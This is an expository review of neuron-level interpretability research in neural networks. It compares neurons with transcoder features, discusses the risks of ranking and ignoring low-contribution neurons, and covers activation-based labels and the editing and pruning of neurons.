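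Neurons represented some specific concepts poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The selected transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the selected neuron almost never was. In a case study of the word "red", the model used three polysemantic neurons. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons separated the meaning more clearly. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents such features, because a transcoder may learn patterns that the model does not use.

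The depth of the layer also matters. Transcoders had far fewer neuron features in early layers than in late ones, which suggests that neurons are better units near the output of a language model. In ResNet-50, however, Colin and colleagues found that learned directions had their greatest advantage over neurons in late layers. The studies used different types of model and different tests, as one compared weights and the other asked people to match images, so neither result should decide the choice of unit for every network.

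The evidence supports starting with neurons to find what controls a specific output, and comparing them with learned features when the neurons' meaning is unclear. Neither choice guarantees an orderly explanation, as Kumar and colleagues' work on fractured representations illustrates.

### Studying the top contributors first

Ranking neurons by contribution is a sensible start. Shilov and colleagues checked their activation-times-gradient scores against neurons for addition that another study had found by a different method. The 40 highest-scoring neurons included 60.7% to 93.3% of those known neurons, depending on the task.

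The highest-ranked neurons may not be specific to the task. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every circuit. At least three of these are also among Shilov and colleagues' "always on" neurons, although the studies used different versions of Llama 3.1 8B and different tasks. Such neurons may be necessary for the model to work, but studying them explains little about how it handles capitals or grammar. Comparing each neuron's contribution on the task with its contribution on unrelated inputs would help identify neurons that are not task-specific.

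The ranking of neurons also depends on which output the analyst is studying. A neuron that doesn't affect the choice between "have" and "has" may still be important for producing a verb at all, so the analyst should choose the output before ranking the neurons.

### Ignoring the rest

Ignoring neurons with small contributions is riskier. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a score and 10,000 others each add 0.001. Each group adds 10 in total. Because the index of distributed computation squares the contributions, the ten strongest neurons receive 99.9% of the shares, although they supply only half of the score. A plot of the cumulative sum of contributions, from largest to smallest, would show how much of the score is missing when the small ones are ignored.

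The agreement experiment offers stronger support for leaving neurons out, because Arora and colleagues tested the selected neurons together. But they kept the other neurons at their average values, which may still provide a constant signal that the model depends on. They also left the attention heads running. And the margin between two verb forms can persist even if another word now scores higher than both. A circuit that explains why "have" scores higher than "has" may therefore leave out much of what produces the model's next word.

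Scores from removing one neuron at a time are particularly unsafe for deciding which neurons to ignore, because they miss redundant groups such as Shilov and colleagues' six neurons for the word after "an". Before ignoring low-scoring neurons, researchers should disable them together and test the network on both common and rare inputs.

### Labelling a neuron by where it is active

Labels based on activations are often reasonable summaries of what drives a neuron. Bau and colleagues' 2017 method labels a filter by the regions where it is most active. Evaluators found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive for the filters they could interpret in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the available concepts did not cover many simple patterns.

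A neuron's strongest activations may make it seem easier to interpret than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when only the highest activations were considered, but that the neurons were less interpretable when a wider range was sampled. A label based on the ten strongest-activating examples may therefore miss other inputs where the neuron is active and affects the output.

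Labels can also miss what a neuron does in a particular task. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems and plotted each neuron's contribution on a grid, with one of the two added numbers on each axis. Some grids had clear diagonal stripes where the sum ended in a particular digit. One neuron's contribution almost perfectly separated sums ending in 1 from all others, but its automatic label described it as responding to "and" before lists. Another neuron indicated sums ending in 7, and its label included years ending in 7.

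To check against chance patterns, the researchers searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. They found only one that separates odd from even sums and one linked to divisibility by 5. Both exceptions make sense in decimal arithmetic because 2 and 5 divide 10. The striped maps are better evidence about addition than the general labels are, but they don't show what the same neurons do outside arithmetic. The label about years gives a hint about that.

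### Editing or pruning by score

Changing a neuron's strength tests its contribution score more directly than labelling the neuron does. Arora and colleagues varied the strength of one "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal value. For most of 50 questions, this could switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state's name. The neuron therefore controls these answers, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it controls others. Similarly, changing the neuron linked to sums ending in 7 might also affect how the model handles years.

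Scores based on gradients may not predict the effects of large edits. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that changing highly ranked neurons in a model with about 2 billion parameters could alter its answers. The predicted effects were fairly accurate when a few neurons changed but too large when many changed together. The post covers only about 20 hours of work on a few types of prompt, but this kind of error is to be expected because gradients give a straight-line estimate.

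Pruning creates another difficulty because the remaining neurons have to work without the deleted ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token. At first the model predicted poorly, and the error in a layer's output was larger than if they had replaced that output with its average. After they trained a linear correction, the predictions matched the original model's more closely than predictions made with transcoders did, although the layer outputs still matched less well. The neurons they kept contained much of the information needed for prediction, but the rest of the model could not use it properly without the correction.

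This method selects different neurons for each token, so it does not show which neurons an engineer can delete permanently. A neuron that is rarely selected may be essential for an unusual phrase, so the engineer should test the pruned network on rare inputs as well as measure its average performance. Deleting one of two duplicate neurons also makes the other indispensable, so the engineer should recalculate the scores after each round of deletions.
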